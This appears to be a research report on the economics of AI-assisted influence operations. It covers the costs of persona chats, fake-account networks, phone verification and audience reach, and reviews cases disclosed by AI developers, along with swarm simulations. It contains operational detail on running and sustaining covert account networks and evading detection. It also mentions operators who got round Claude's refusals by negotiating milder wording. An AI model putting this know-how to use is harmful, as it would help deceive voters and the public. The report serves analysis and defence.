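Suppose a worker earns $3 an hour and can keep ten conversations going through a 40-hour week. Each conversation takes four hours of paid time and costs $12. If the worker sends 40 replies in each, every reply takes six minutes. If a model writes the replies and a worker on the same wage reviews them five times as fast, the labor costs $2.40 per conversation. The computing costs about 3 cents per conversation at the price of GPT-6 Luna, assuming a 2,000-token persona file and messages of 100 tokens. Nearly all of that pays for rereading the file and the conversation before every reply. With a model forty times as expensive, the computing would cost about a dollar per conversation.

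For the exposure cost, the table uses the 65 cents that the Social Design Agency paid for a click.

| Who replies | Conversation cost | Minimum value of a contact | 200,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $12 | $12.65 | $2.4 million |
| Model with a reviewer | $2.43 | $3.08 | $486,000 |
| Model alone | 3 cents | 68 cents | $6,000 |

Paying agents to talk to all 200,000 people the port campaign reached would have cost 24 times its whole budget. An intelligence service looking for informants can easily justify the expense. If a recruit is worth $10,000 and one contact in a hundred agrees, each contact is worth an average of $100, while paying an agent to talk to them costs $12. Operators therefore had good reason to reserve one-to-one contact for valuable targets.

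Whether conversations with ordinary voters are worth the cost depends on how often they persuade. Chen and colleagues cautiously estimate that advertisements persuade one voter per $100 spent, so an operator should pay no more than that to persuade a voter through conversation. To stay within that limit, an agent would have to persuade 12.7% of contacts, a model with a reviewer 3.1%, and a model alone 0.7%. In the researchers' first experiment, a chatbot did about as well as the video, whose lasting effect was roughly 5 points. At that rate, a model would cost less than advertising for each voter persuaded, with or without a reviewer, but an agent would cost more.

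This result is fragile, however. The experiment's conversations were short, with a median of five chatbot turns. A person at Russian wages could write five replies in half an hour for $1.50, so people could already have held such conversations at a profit. The model's advantage is in long conversations, and nobody knows whether a week of messages persuades more people than five replies do. If advertisements persuade a voter for $7, as the median expert's answer implied, even a model working alone has to persuade about 10% of contacts to match them. The exposure cost may also be too low, because 65 cents buys only a visit to a web page. If one visitor in ten starts talking, exposure costs $6.50 per conversation. At a 5% success rate, the operation would then lose money on voters worth $100 each, even if the conversations themselves were free.

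Going without the reviewer is also riskier in a conversation than in unrelated posts, because one bad reply can ruin the whole conversation. If 1% of replies break character badly enough to expose the persona, the chance of avoiding exposure is 95% over five replies but only 67% over 40. The reviewer costs $2.40, so one who catches every slip is worth paying for if exposure in the 40-reply conversation would do more than about $7 of damage.

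### An activist's voice, copied from 8,400 posts

In the clearest known case of a model holding conversations as someone else, the operators used a real activist's identity. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran (MEK), an opposition group, and its political front. The operators told Claude, in Persian, that it was now the activist, and had it read about 8,400 of his Telegram posts to copy his style. They then used it for live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise they were talking to an AI-assisted account.

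The operators also had the archived messages from these conversations, about 51,944 in all, analysed, and built psychological profiles of dozens of people inside Iran. The impersonation accounts once sent an invented breaking-news headline to more than 30 contacts at the same time.

Claude saved the operators some reading time. At ten seconds each, a person would need 23 hours to read the posts and 144 hours to read the messages. Writing convincingly as the activist would have required a skilled writer who knew Persian politics. The group probably had such writers, since at least four of the people involved worked for its official media. But it could not easily have hired someone to hold many conversations as him at any hour.

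Taking a real activist's identity may have saved the operators more work than the model did. Their targets already knew him, so the operators could skip much of what a stranger must do to get a hearing. But the impersonation also had to be more consistent, because friends remember things the man never put in his public posts, and copying his style does not supply them.

The operation ran on a shared agent platform whose long-term memory files listed banned words, approved sources and rules for managing accounts, so the agent could keep producing material without someone directing each session. The operators still had a committee to approve content, and editors who passed corrected drafts to managers. Anthropic does not say whether anyone approved the live replies. A contact inside Iran would be worth far more than $7 to such a group, so it had strong reason to keep people involved.

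Anthropic's Category Two rating covers the whole operation, including its television, radio and networks of Instagram accounts. Anthropic does not report how many people the conversations persuaded or recruited. The operation had profiles of dozens of people, so it looks more like the traditional cultivation of valuable targets than mass conversation with voters.

### Seven journalists with biographies

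The Iranian operation that OpenAI called Bogus Bylines, which placed nearly 100 articles under seven invented names, needed much less conversation. Its personas had to satisfy an editor who might spend a few minutes checking them. *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026) describes how the operators prepared for that. "Ervin B. Hoskins", supposedly an American freelance writer, had accounts on X, Facebook, Instagram and Threads. ChatGPT wrote a professional biography for "Michael Harrison". The operators also asked ChatGPT to compare each draft with an outlet's submission guidelines and suggest changes.

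One Hoskins column appeared in the Port St. Joe Star, a weekly paper in Florida. The publisher, David Adlerstein, did not check who Hoskins was because the column came from PeaceVoice, an organisation that had sent him articles for years. PeaceVoice didn't know who Hoskins was either. Whoever ran the persona had to convince only PeaceVoice to get the column into the newspaper.

Simple checks could have raised doubts about these identities. Location information on Hoskins's accounts pointed to Iran, and Meta removed his Instagram account in August 2026. The Harrison name had already come up in March, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026). The operation's articles still kept appearing until October, so some editors evidently did not make these checks.

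A model's ability to stay in character saved little here. Nearly 100 articles over 15 months is about one a month for each of the seven personas, and one person could keep track of seven biographies on a sheet of paper. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI as saying that this operation and its Russian counterpart "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

### The experiment on Reddit

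Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich tested AI personas on users of r/ChangeMyView who did not know they were in an experiment. Olejnik took his threads from the same forum. Users there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes or significantly challenges their view. According to The Decoder, the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments and received 137 deltas, about one for every 13 comments.

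In some comments, the AI took on an invented identity. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* lists a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The system was not fully automatic, because the researchers reviewed the comments before posting them, as Willison notes in *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments*. Reviewing about 15 comments a day took little work.

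The forum's users had not consented, and its rules forbade AI-generated comments. The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject's importance justified doing so, according to eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*. The moderators replied that OpenAI had used data from the same forum to study persuasion without experimenting on people who had not consented. *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, by Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias, called the experiment unethical. The university stood by its approval of the study but warned the principal investigator, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Reddit threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

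The headline of PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* puts the AI posts at three to six times as persuasive as human ones, and this is the result most people remember. It is weak evidence about influence operations because it compares the AI with unpaid users, many of whom comment casually, rather than with professional persuaders. People who post on r/ChangeMyView have also asked to hear the other side, unlike most targets of an operation. A delta can mean only that a comment made someone think, and nobody checked whether the change lasted. Since no full paper appeared, outsiders can't examine how the researchers calculated the ratio.

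The totals also don't show what the false identities contributed, because they combine comments that claimed a personal history with comments that didn't. Reddit's spam filters eventually hid the posts of 21 of the 34 accounts, according to *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of press coverage.

### Whether the false identity persuades

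Chen and colleagues separately tested one part of a false identity, the claim to be human. In their first experiment, with 5,198 participants, Claude argued for letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower college fees that states charge their residents. It told some participants that it was a human and others that it was an AI. The chatbots raised support for immigrants by an average of 0.363 points on a five-point scale. Claiming to be human added 0.00 points immediately and 0.018 points after five weeks, and neither figure differs significantly from zero. The researchers cite three other studies in which labelling the author as human or AI also made little difference.

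The immediate result is fairly precise. Within its margin of error, the human label could have added at most about 0.065 points, or 18% of the chatbot's effect. After five weeks, fewer people were left in the study and the effect had shrunk, so the label could account for almost half of it.

This is limited evidence that an operator could let a chatbot admit to being software and lose almost nothing. The participants were already in the chat, so the persona did not have to get anyone to open a message. The chatbot claimed only to be human, and some participants may not have believed it. Neither version said who was behind it, which is what influence operations usually lie about. A reader of the Port St. Joe Star might care a great deal that Hoskins was writing from Iran, but not whether he used ChatGPT.

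Personas also give operators access that arguments alone could not. PeaceVoice would hardly have circulated a column from an anonymous Iranian account, and the activist's contacts would probably not have discussed politics with a stranger. The access can be fragile. Tom's Hardware's *News site linked to OpenAI super PAC sent bots posing as journalists* describes a site whose automated reporters emailed real people for quotes. One recipient became suspicious because the questions were loaded and the "reporter" offered only a written interview, whereas a human agent could have talked by phone. He passed the email to the head of an AI safety group, whose investigation exposed the site.

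Personas can also be used to build trust over time, but a five-turn chat is too short for that trust to develop. A third use is to create the appearance of consensus. A hundred personas who all oppose a port lease may sway a reader because so many people seem to agree, even if each persona is unconvincing. To measure that effect, an experiment would have to vary the number of personas each participant meets, and Chen and colleagues' participants met only one.

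The operator behind Deadshot thought identity mattered. It ran about 300 fake influencer accounts and copied the identity of a real Swiss organisation for a front group. It also wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council, with instructions that neither speech mention the Emirates. In internal reports, the operator called the network's supposed independence its "greatest strategic asset". Anthropic could not confirm that the testimony reached the council.

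## Running accounts and campaigns with fewer people

A network like Deadshot's 300 influencer accounts takes work to run even if a model writes every post. Someone has to open the accounts, keep them active, answer replies, report to whoever is paying and replace the accounts that platforms delete. An AI agent, a model connected to software that lets it take a series of actions on its own, can do much of this. But most platforms ask for a phone number, which an agent can't supply.

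| Task | What software or a model can do | What the operator still has to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Fill in forms, write biographies, make profile pictures | Phone numbers and email addresses, or ready-made accounts |
| Upkeep | Choose what to follow, like and post so that an account has a history | Internet addresses, sometimes phones |
| Scheduling | Publish posts at set times | Almost nothing |
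| Replying | Read comments and answer them | Computing |
| Reporting | Collect results and write them up | Computing |
| Replacement | Notice a lost account and set up another | New numbers or accounts, and a new following |

Ordinary software could publish posts on a schedule long before language models existed. Language models can also handle tasks that require reading, such as deciding how to answer a comment.

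In *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*, a report for a NATO-affiliated research centre in Latvia, Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts (2026) tested how much of this work can be automated. They connected ChatGPT and an image generator to a commercial publishing service. Once set up, the system wrote and illustrated posts, published them on seven platforms and logged the results by itself. They also wrote software that registered accounts automatically on TikTok, Instagram, X and YouTube, though Facebook and Bluesky suspended such accounts at once. The team had only 28 posting accounts, so the test is weak evidence about whether a thousand would survive.

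### What an account costs and how long it lasts

To open an account, a user usually has to enter a code that the platform sends by text message. Vendors with thousands of SIM cards rent out phone numbers to receive a single code. *Mapping the online manipulation economy*, a paper in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks these vendors' prices for more than 500 platforms.

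The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, from December 2025, gives average prices for the year to July 2025. A verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, where SIM cards are expensive and buyers have to show photo ID. It cost 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in the United Kingdom and 8 cents in Russia.

An operator can often avoid the expensive countries, because most readers won't notice that a Facebook account posting about an American election was registered in Russia. WhatsApp and Telegram show users' phone numbers, so operators need local ones. The average price of a verification was $1.02 on WhatsApp and 89 cents on Telegram. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram, probably because demand increased. The researchers found no such link for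 Facebook or Instagram.

The list price can understate the cost of a working account, because many verifications fail. When the Cambridge team tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large vendor's phone numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. At 8 cents an attempt, a working account would cost 38 cents from the first vendor and less than 9 cents from the second.

Operators can also buy finished accounts. The next table combines the Cambridge verification prices with figures from Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues. They bought likes, comments and followers in late 2025, identified the 30,011 accounts that delivered them, and checked five weeks later how many had disappeared. The last column estimates the average lifetime of an account, assuming that a platform removes the same share of the surviving accounts every week. On X, for example, 18% survived the five weeks,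 so the average lifetime is −5 ÷ ln(0.18), or about three weeks.

| Platform | Verification (US cents) | Ready-made account (euro cents) | Removed within five weeks | Implied average lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 10 | 0.8 | 22% | 20 weeks |
| X | 10 | 1.3 | 82% | 3 weeks |
| YouTube | Not given | 6.7 | 55% | 6 weeks |
| TikTok | 11 | 7.2 | 4% | Over 2 years |
| Facebook | 8 | 8.6 | 39% | 10 weeks |
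| Bluesky | Not given | 11.6 | 55% | 6 weeks |
| VKontakte | Not given | 71.5 | 96% | Under 2 weeks |

These lifetimes are rough, and the one for TikTok extrapolates from five weeks of data to two years. The accounts also belonged to sellers of bulk engagement, and platforms probably catch such accounts sooner than carefully maintained personas. Accounts in Doppelganger, a real influence operation, lasted somewhat longer on X. Science Feedback's *Twitter/X fails to act on Doppelganger-related notices* describes 1,366 accounts that each posted for the campaign in June 2024. X had suspended about half of them by early September, which implies an average lifetime of nearly four months.

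New accounts are the most likely to be suspended. Among newly created Twitter accounts that the platform suspended during two political events in 2022, the median lifespan was one day, according to *How does Twitter account moderation work?* An account that survives its first week will therefore probably last longer than average.

The platforms that Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues tested removed an average of 13% of accounts in 2024 and 50% in 2025. But platforms don't always act on each other's discoveries. Stanford Internet Observatory's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* followed 90 X accounts that Meta had publicly tied to a Chinese network. X suspended most of them only after press coverage, and five were still active in April 2024.

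### A thousand accounts for a month

An account's monthly cost combines these prices with labour:

**monthly cost = (purchase price + set-up labour) ÷ lifetime in months + upkeep labour + running costs**

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 accounts on X. Each account costs 10 cents to verify, takes 15 minutes to set up and lasts three months, so the operator replaces 333 a month. Workers earn $3 an hour and work 160 hours a month. At the Internet Research Agency's pace of 50 tweets a day, one worker could run 20 accounts, posting two or three times from each per working day. In the automated version, AI agents write the posts and one supervisor oversees 200 accounts. Internet addresses are assumed to cost $1 per account. Computing costs about 10 cents per account at the price of GPT-6 Luna, if the agent reads 20,000 tokens before each post.

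| Monthly cost of 1,000 accounts | Human upkeep | Automated upkeep |
|---|---|---|
| Verification | $33 | $33 |
| Set-up labour | $250 | $0 |
| Upkeep labour | $24,000 (50 workers) | $2,400 (5 supervisors) |
| Internet addresses | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Computing | $0 | $100 |
| Total | $25,283 | $3,533 |

Automation cuts costs by 86%, and nearly all of the savings are wages. Some of these savings overlap with those on short posts, because the 50 workers both write and publish the tweets. The port agency's budget lists account costs separately from writing costs. Cutting only its $15,000 account costs by 86% would lower its cost per persuaded person from $62.50 to about $54.

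Bought inputs make up 4% of the cost when people maintain the accounts and 29% when software does. If every account needed a phone number at the average Japanese price, bought inputs would make up about half of the automated total. Rules that make SIM cards more expensive, which the Cambridge team recommends considering, would therefore raise an automated network's costs by a far larger percentage than a staffed troll farm's.

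Replacing accounts that are taken down costs little. If the average account lasted three weeks instead of three months, the automated operator would spend only about $110 more a month on verification. Maintaining accounts that are lost before they can be used costs more. If an account needs two weeks of ordinary activity before it looks real enough to use, then with a three-week average lifetime, half of all accounts are lost before they are ready. The operator then has to maintain about 2,000 accounts to have 1,000 in use, which doubles almost every cost in the table. Followers are even harder to replace, and vendors' prices for empty accounts don't include them.

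### Whose work the model took over

Five of Anthropic's cases from 2026 show models doing different people's jobs, and only some of those people would have run accounts.

In the operation aimed at Malaysia, Claude mainly replaced programmers. Users linked to BBS Bilisim Teknolojileri, a technology company in Istanbul, had it build the dashboards that controlled about 1,000 fake X accounts. The dashboards included software that kept new accounts looking ordinary before putting them to use. The users also used census data and millions of voter records to build a system for targeting voters in all 222 parliamentary constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. Claude refused some requests, and the users negotiated milder wording.

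Programming is a one-off cost. If three developers, each paid $3,000 a month, would have needed six months to build the platform, Claude saved the company $54,000, whether the platform then ran 1,000 accounts or 100,000. Finished software can also keep running after the AI developer bans the user who wrote it. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two on the Breakout Scale and found no sign that it had reached real communities. The company that built the platform had also sought a contract with Malaysia's communications regulator, apparently without success.

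In the Bangladeshi operation, one man did the work of a small newsroom. Working from Gaibandha District, he rotated through 29 Claude accounts, partly to avoid usage limits, and produced at least 1,500 headlines, 300 invented stories and 1,500 image prompts. A journalist writing three stories a day would have needed 100 working days for the stories alone. The man's software turned the text into audio and video, and a second program scheduled the videos on YouTube a month ahead. He aimed them at rural Awami League supporters who could not read well, so video mattered more than polished writing.

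Anthropic rated this operation Category Three because matching videos appeared on several channels on Facebook, YouTube and TikTok. It found no evidence of an audience beyond those channels, but the rating is higher than that of the Malaysian platform, which had a thousand accounts.

Without the model, the operator behind Deadshot would have needed researchers and speechwriters. One person ran five lines of work at once: the influencer network, the front organisation, the UN testimony, files on 18 members of the European Parliament and on journalists, and dossiers on UN experts who had criticised the Emirates over Sudan. The standing doctrine file meant that nobody had to brief the model again each time. The operation still paid for its social media network and needed two people to deliver speeches in Geneva. Its Category Three rating means that it was active on several platforms, but with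 no confirmed public attention or effect on policy.

Staff at three Iranian state propaganda institutions used Claude to produce operating manuals, persona systems, schedules for amplifying posts and databases of targets. One institution produced a nine-part plan for international influence and arrangements for the Supreme Leader's funeral. Anthropic estimates that this work would otherwise have required a fully staffed programme office.

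But planning was only part of the expense. One of the institutions, in a seminary in Mashhad, also ran a "content factory" with dozens of activists and paid to promote its material on more than 100 channels. Anthropic saw the content spread through channels sympathetic to the Revolutionary Guards and rated the operation Category Three. For the port agency, free planning would save at most $10,000 of its $100,000. A large bureaucracy like the Company could save more, because over half its budget went to management and other expenses besides articles and placement.

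The Russian operation in the Central African Republic, which received Anthropic's highest rating, used Claude to manage employees. Claude wrote their contracts and job descriptions, and the operator asked it which employees to keep after scoring their articles.

### Swarms in theory, simulation and practice

None of these operators had a network of agents that ran a campaign by itself. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, call such a network a malicious AI swarm. Its agents keep lasting identities and memories, and they coordinate towards a shared goal while varying what they write. They also adapt to reactions in real time, need little human oversight and can work across platforms. The paper argues that swarms could run millions of small experiments and spread the most successful messages faster than any human team.

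It cites the Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign as an example of human limits. In that campaign, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. A swarm of AI agents could post more often and learn faster, but it would still have to reach people outside that 1%.

By October 2026 there was no clear evidence of fully autonomous swarms operating at scale, according to Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*. They describe a ladder with four levels:

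1. People use models to write and translate.
2. People direct many distinct AI personas.
3. Agents adjust their messages and targets to reactions, with less supervision.
4. Agents also revise the campaign's intermediate goals.

The Bangladeshi pipeline ran with almost no supervision, but it was not a swarm because it produced the same fixed batches whatever viewers did. The 300 influencer accounts in the Emirati operation looked like separate people but followed one person's plan, which puts them at about the second level. Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues expect teams of people and AI to come before full autonomy, because people supply local knowledge, established accounts and credibility.

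There is some field evidence of automated conversation. The University of Cambridge mentions a network of 1,140 X accounts that used generative AI to hold conversations. But the strongest claims about coordination come from simulations in which AI models also play the audience.

*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) simulated a social network for 50 rounds with ten AI operators and 40 AI agents playing ordinary users. The operators had to promote a candidate and a hashtag. When they knew only the goal, 82% of their re-shares went to other operators' posts. That figure rose to 96% when they knew who their teammates were, and was 94% when they also met regularly to vote on strategy. In this small setting, telling the operators who their teammates were replaced most of the work of a human coordinator.

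Better coordination also increased re-shares by the simulated public, from 0.75 per post with only a shared goal to 1.19 with voting. Comments stayed at about one for every three posts, and the operators did not reach a more varied audience.

*IO Factory* (Olejnik, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes far larger experiments. The main ones had 10,000 simulated civilians and 1,000 operators, and one test had ten times as many of each. The researchers ran each campaign 13 times and compared every run with a matching one without operators. The civilians' opinions shifted in the intended direction on all three questions, including trust in Russia and support for eating insects.

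These results can't be converted into a number of real people persuaded. The researchers wrote the rule that determined how far each message could sway a civilian, the results are on the simulator's own scale, and the paper states that they do not estimate real-world persuasion. The simulation also had one operator for every ten members of the public, whereas the Malaysian platform had about 1,000 accounts for millions of voters. The paper lists platform moderation among the features still to add. The experiment is good evidence that software can keep thousands of agents working through the stages of a campaign, but it provides no evidence that real accounts would survive or that real people would be persuaded.

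### How reliable an agent has to be

The automated budget depends on one supervisor managing 200 accounts where a worker used to manage 20. Whether that is possible depends on how often the agents need help:

**days between problems = 30 × accounts per supervisor × hours per problem ÷ hours worked per month**

If each problem takes 15 minutes to fix, an agent must run for 30 × 200 × 0.25 ÷ 160 = 9.4 days between problems. At 50 posts a month, that is about one problem in 16 posts, which is not a demanding standard. This calculation assumes that supervisors spend all their time fixing known problems. If they spend half their time looking for problems, the agent must run for about 19 days between them.

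A supervisor may have time to fix an agent's mistake, but the mistake can still cost the operation more than automation saves. Automated upkeep saves $21.50 per account each month, after computing costs. The table shows how long an agent must run between mistakes, on average, for them to cost less than that, counting only mistakes a human worker would have avoided.

| Damage per mistake | Time an agent must run between mistakes |
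|---|---|
| $1 | 1.4 days |
| $20 | 28 days |
| $1,000 | Nearly 4 years |

The supervisor's time sets the threshold at 9 to 19 days when mistakes are cheap, but the damage sets it when they are costly. If each mistake cost $20, an agent that needed help every nine days would cost more in damage than it saved in wages, even though one supervisor could keep up with 200 such agents.

Anthropic's cases don't show how often agents running fake accounts make mistakes, and operators have little reason to publish their error rates. The Bangladeshi operator evidently trusted his software enough to schedule videos a month ahead, but posting scheduled videos doesn't require replying to anyone.

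### Mistakes that a whole network shares

These calculations treat each account's mistakes as separate. Suppose each of 1,000 accounts has a 1% chance of exposure every month. If the causes are unrelated, the operator loses about ten accounts a month and replaces them for a dollar. If all the accounts depend on the same instructions or server, the operator may lose none for years and then lose the whole network in a day. The average loss is ten accounts a month in both cases, but in the second case the operator has a 3% chance of losing the whole network during a three-month campaign and a 21% chance over two years.

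Automation makes it more likely that accounts will behave alike because they share a source. A thousand agents may have the same model, doctrine file and supervisor, while fifty human workers write in their own styles and keep irregular hours. In the experiment by Orlando and colleagues, the operators' posts had an average similarity of about 0.9 on a scale where identical texts score 1, compared with about 0.62 for the ordinary agents. Similarity increased slightly as the operators' coordination improved, so the information that helped them work together also made them easier to recognise as a group.

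Schroeder, Cha and colleagues expect the opposite problem, that agents with varied voices and irregular hours will escape detectors that look for identical behaviour. *TeleTwin* (2026) cites an experiment in which bot detectors trained on traditional data lost accuracy against a simulated network run by language models. But varied wording doesn't remove every common feature. Shared hosting tied the French agency's 70 news sites to one account, and on June 4, 2026, accounts in the Emirati network posted near-identical graphics under a single hashtag.

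A platform can also expose many accounts at once without any of them making a mistake. Grey Dynamics' *Covert Influence Ops or Ragebait?* reports that when X began showing where accounts were based, it revealed that the owners of many influential political accounts had misrepresented their location. The article found no clear connection to particular governments, and some of the owners may only have wanted advertising money. A supervisor checking individual posts would not have prevented this. Running several unconnected networks would limit the damage, but each would need its own set-up and supervision, which would reduce the savings.

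How much a mass takedown hurts an operation depends on what its accounts had built up. In 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, of which roughly 200 had posted about American AI and energy policy. At the price Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found for ready-made X accounts, 200,000 would cost €2,600. DiResta, in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again*, reports that Darren Linvill reconstructed some of the activity and found essentially no audience. She also recalls six Chinese and Iranian networks that Twitter removed before the 2022 US midterm elections. Of their 705,864 tweets, 84% had received no likes.

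## The cost of getting people to see the content

A fake account costs a few cents because it comes with no audience. The operator has to buy an audience, build one over years or borrow someone else's. Chen and colleagues calculated the cost of buying an audience for an ordinary video advertisement and for a conversation with a chatbot.

### What a view and a conversation cost

At $50 per thousand views and a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points, the video advertisement costs $100 per persuaded voter. With a chatbot, people must also agree to talk to it. To measure the cost of getting them to agree, the researchers spent $199.74 in February 2025 on advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to chat with an AI. The advertisements reached 14,523 accounts and produced 650 clicks, and 55 people typed at least one message to the chatbot.

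That comes to $3.63 of advertising per conversation. Running the model added about 5 cents, for a total of $3.68. The researchers did not measure whether these 55 people changed their minds, so they used the 5-point lasting effect from their survey experiment. At that rate, 20 conversations would persuade one voter, and each persuaded voter would cost $3.68 ÷ 0.05, or about $74.

They also tried paying people to chat. In March they offered a $1 gift card and got 102 conversations for $96.35 in advertising and $168 in gift cards. On Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, a conversation costs about $2.39, including the site's fees.

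| Route | Cost per view or conversation | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | 0.05 points | $100 |
| Chat, through an advertisement | $3.68 | 5 points | $74 |
| Chat, through an advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | 5 points | $53 |
| Chat, through Prolific | $2.39 | 5 points | $48 |

The model accounts for 1.4% of the $3.68, so making it free would only lower the $74 to $73. A more persuasive model would lower the cost much more, because doubling the effect halves the cost.

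### Why the conversation gets a hundred times the effect

In the survey experiments, the video and the chatbot were about equally persuasive. The cost estimate nevertheless uses the chatbot's full experimental effect but only 1% of the video's. If it used 1% for both, the estimated cost per voter persuaded by the chatbot would be $7,360.

There is a good reason to treat them differently. Most people who see an advertisement ignore it, while someone who types a message to a chatbot is already paying attention. The people who ignored the invitation to chat are in the calculation too, but they appear in the price of a conversation instead of in its effect. Counting both routes per thousand people reached makes the comparison fairer:

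| Per thousand people reached | Video advertisement | Invitation to chat |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | $50 | $13.94 |
| People who pay attention | 10 (assumed) | 3.8 (measured) |
| Voters persuaded, at 5 points each | 0.5 | 0.19 |
| Cost per persuaded voter | $100 | $74 |

Seen this way, the video persuades more than twice as many people but costs over three times as much to show. The chatbot's advantage therefore depends on the price of the video. The researchers chose a high price, $50, which came from campaign practitioners describing the 2024 election season. By Google's own figures, this kind of unskippable advertisement costs $2.70 to $8.10 per thousand views. At those prices the video would cost $5 to $16 per persuaded voter, far less than any of the chatbot estimates.

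The assumed 1% matters just as much. If it is replaced with the median expert's estimate of 14%, the video costs about $7 per persuaded voter, even at $50 per thousand views. To match that at $3.68 a conversation, a chatbot would have to persuade more than half the people it talked to. Chen and colleagues chose cautious values for the video and a generous one for the chatbot, so their results don't show that conversations are cheaper than video.

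### Whether five points survive outside a survey

Chen and colleagues report a lasting 5-point rise in support for lower college fees for undocumented immigrants. Their detailed results put that rise at 6.9 points, and the rises on two related questions at 5.4 and 3.6, so 5 is closer to the average of the three. Each persuaded voter would cost $53 based on the largest of these effects and $102 based on the smallest. In a second experiment, a newer model immediately moved opinion on immigration by 20 points, but opinion on which restrooms transgender people may use by only 6. The researchers did not follow up with these participants, but if the effect faded as it had in the first experiment, each voter persuaded on the restroom question would cost about $160.

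A larger doubt is whether people reached through Meta engage as much as the participants in the experiments, who were paid through Prolific. In the first experiment, participants typically wrote four messages, totalling about 98 words, whereas on Meta one message was enough to count as a conversation. Even when the researchers offered a dollar, 59% of those who opened the chat typed nothing, so they saw only the chatbot's opening line, which contained no argument. Chen and colleagues compared the transcripts and found the Prolific participants more willing to engage, and they acknowledge that their estimate may overstate the chatbot's effect. If a conversation outside the experiments were half as effective as one in them, the $74 cost would rise to $147.

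The price of a conversation is also uncertain, because the estimate is based on 55 people. The cost per persuaded voter could be anywhere from $57 to $97 by chance alone. An influence operation would probably pay more than a university, whose name tends to raise response rates. The researchers paid 31 cents a click, and 8.5% of those clicks led to a conversation. At the 65 cents a click that the Social Design Agency paid, and with the same conversion rate, a persuaded voter would cost about $155.

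### How many people will agree to chat

It is also hard to buy cheap conversations in large numbers. Prolific has around 110,000 active users in the United States. Talking to all of them would cost about $263,000 and, assuming an effect of 5 percentage points, persuade 5,500 people.

Meta's audience is much larger, but few people respond. The advertisement offering a dollar reached 8,253 users and led to 73 conversations in which the person wrote at least twice. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans, about half of all adults, would produce 1.1 million such conversations and 57,000 persuaded voters. It would cost about $4.2 million, or $73 per persuaded voter, which is higher than the $53 estimate because that figure includes people who wrote only once. The operator would also have to send about 2.6 million gift cards, which would be difficult to do covertly. The response rate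 would probably fall too, since the people most willing to chat would answer first.

A video campaign on YouTube could reach an estimated 42 million people in a month for $2.1 million and persuade 21,000 of them. Viewers don't have to agree to see it. Chen and colleagues conclude that chatbots do not yet have much greater potential for mass persuasion than existing methods, but this could change if it becomes easier to get people to talk with them.

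### How far operations got in 2026

Few operations publish anything like advertising records, so the best evidence on their recent reach comes from AI developers. The table lists the influence operations that OpenAI and Anthropic described in 2026, with their ratings on the six-category Breakout Scale.

| Operation | Developer | Category | Observed audience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark Clark, Russian hoax in Peru | OpenAI | Five | Media coverage in Peru and Poland |
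| Central African radio, Russian | Anthropic | Four | Daily broadcasts, number of listeners unknown |
| Bogus Bylines, Iranian articles | OpenAI | Four | Nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets |
| No Bell, Russian, aimed at Africa | OpenAI | Four (low end) | 53 articles under one invented name |
| Trolling Stone, aimed at Argentina | OpenAI | Four (low end) | Some regional news sites, under ten reactions to a typical Facebook post |
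| Fish Food, Russian | OpenAI | Three (top end) | From 57 to over 150,000 views per tweet |
| International Burke Institute, Russian | OpenAI | Three (low end) | Few views, but 10,000 to 20,000 followers per Telegram channel |
| Iranian state institutions | Anthropic | Three | Spread by sympathetic channels |
| Emirati influencer network | Anthropic | Three | No confirmed public attention |
| Bangladeshi fake news | Anthropic | Three | None found beyond the channels that posted the videos |
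| Data Center Bandwagon, Chinese | OpenAI | Two | No meaningful breakout |
| LKM's 70 news sites, French | Anthropic | Two | Little visible engagement |
| Malaysian platform, Turkish-linked | Anthropic | Two | Millions of views on its own dashboard, unverified |
| MEK, Iranian opposition | Anthropic | Two | Engagement unconfirmed |
| Tech and Tariffs, Chinese | OpenAI | One | Little or none |
| Kenyan tweets | Anthropic | One | No real people reached |
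| "Cyber special operations", Chinese | OpenAI | Not rated | Under 150 of more than 50,000 posts drew over 300 shares or comments |
| Russian state-media desks | Anthropic | Not rated | Broadcast on air, about 2,000 views for one matched post |

All five operations in Category Four or Five used outlets that already had an audience, and none reached those categories through its own social media accounts. The largest Facebook page of the No Bell operation had about 3,000 followers, but African news sites published its articles under the name "Dr Manuel Godsin", a supposed Norwegian-trained academic who apparently doesn't exist.

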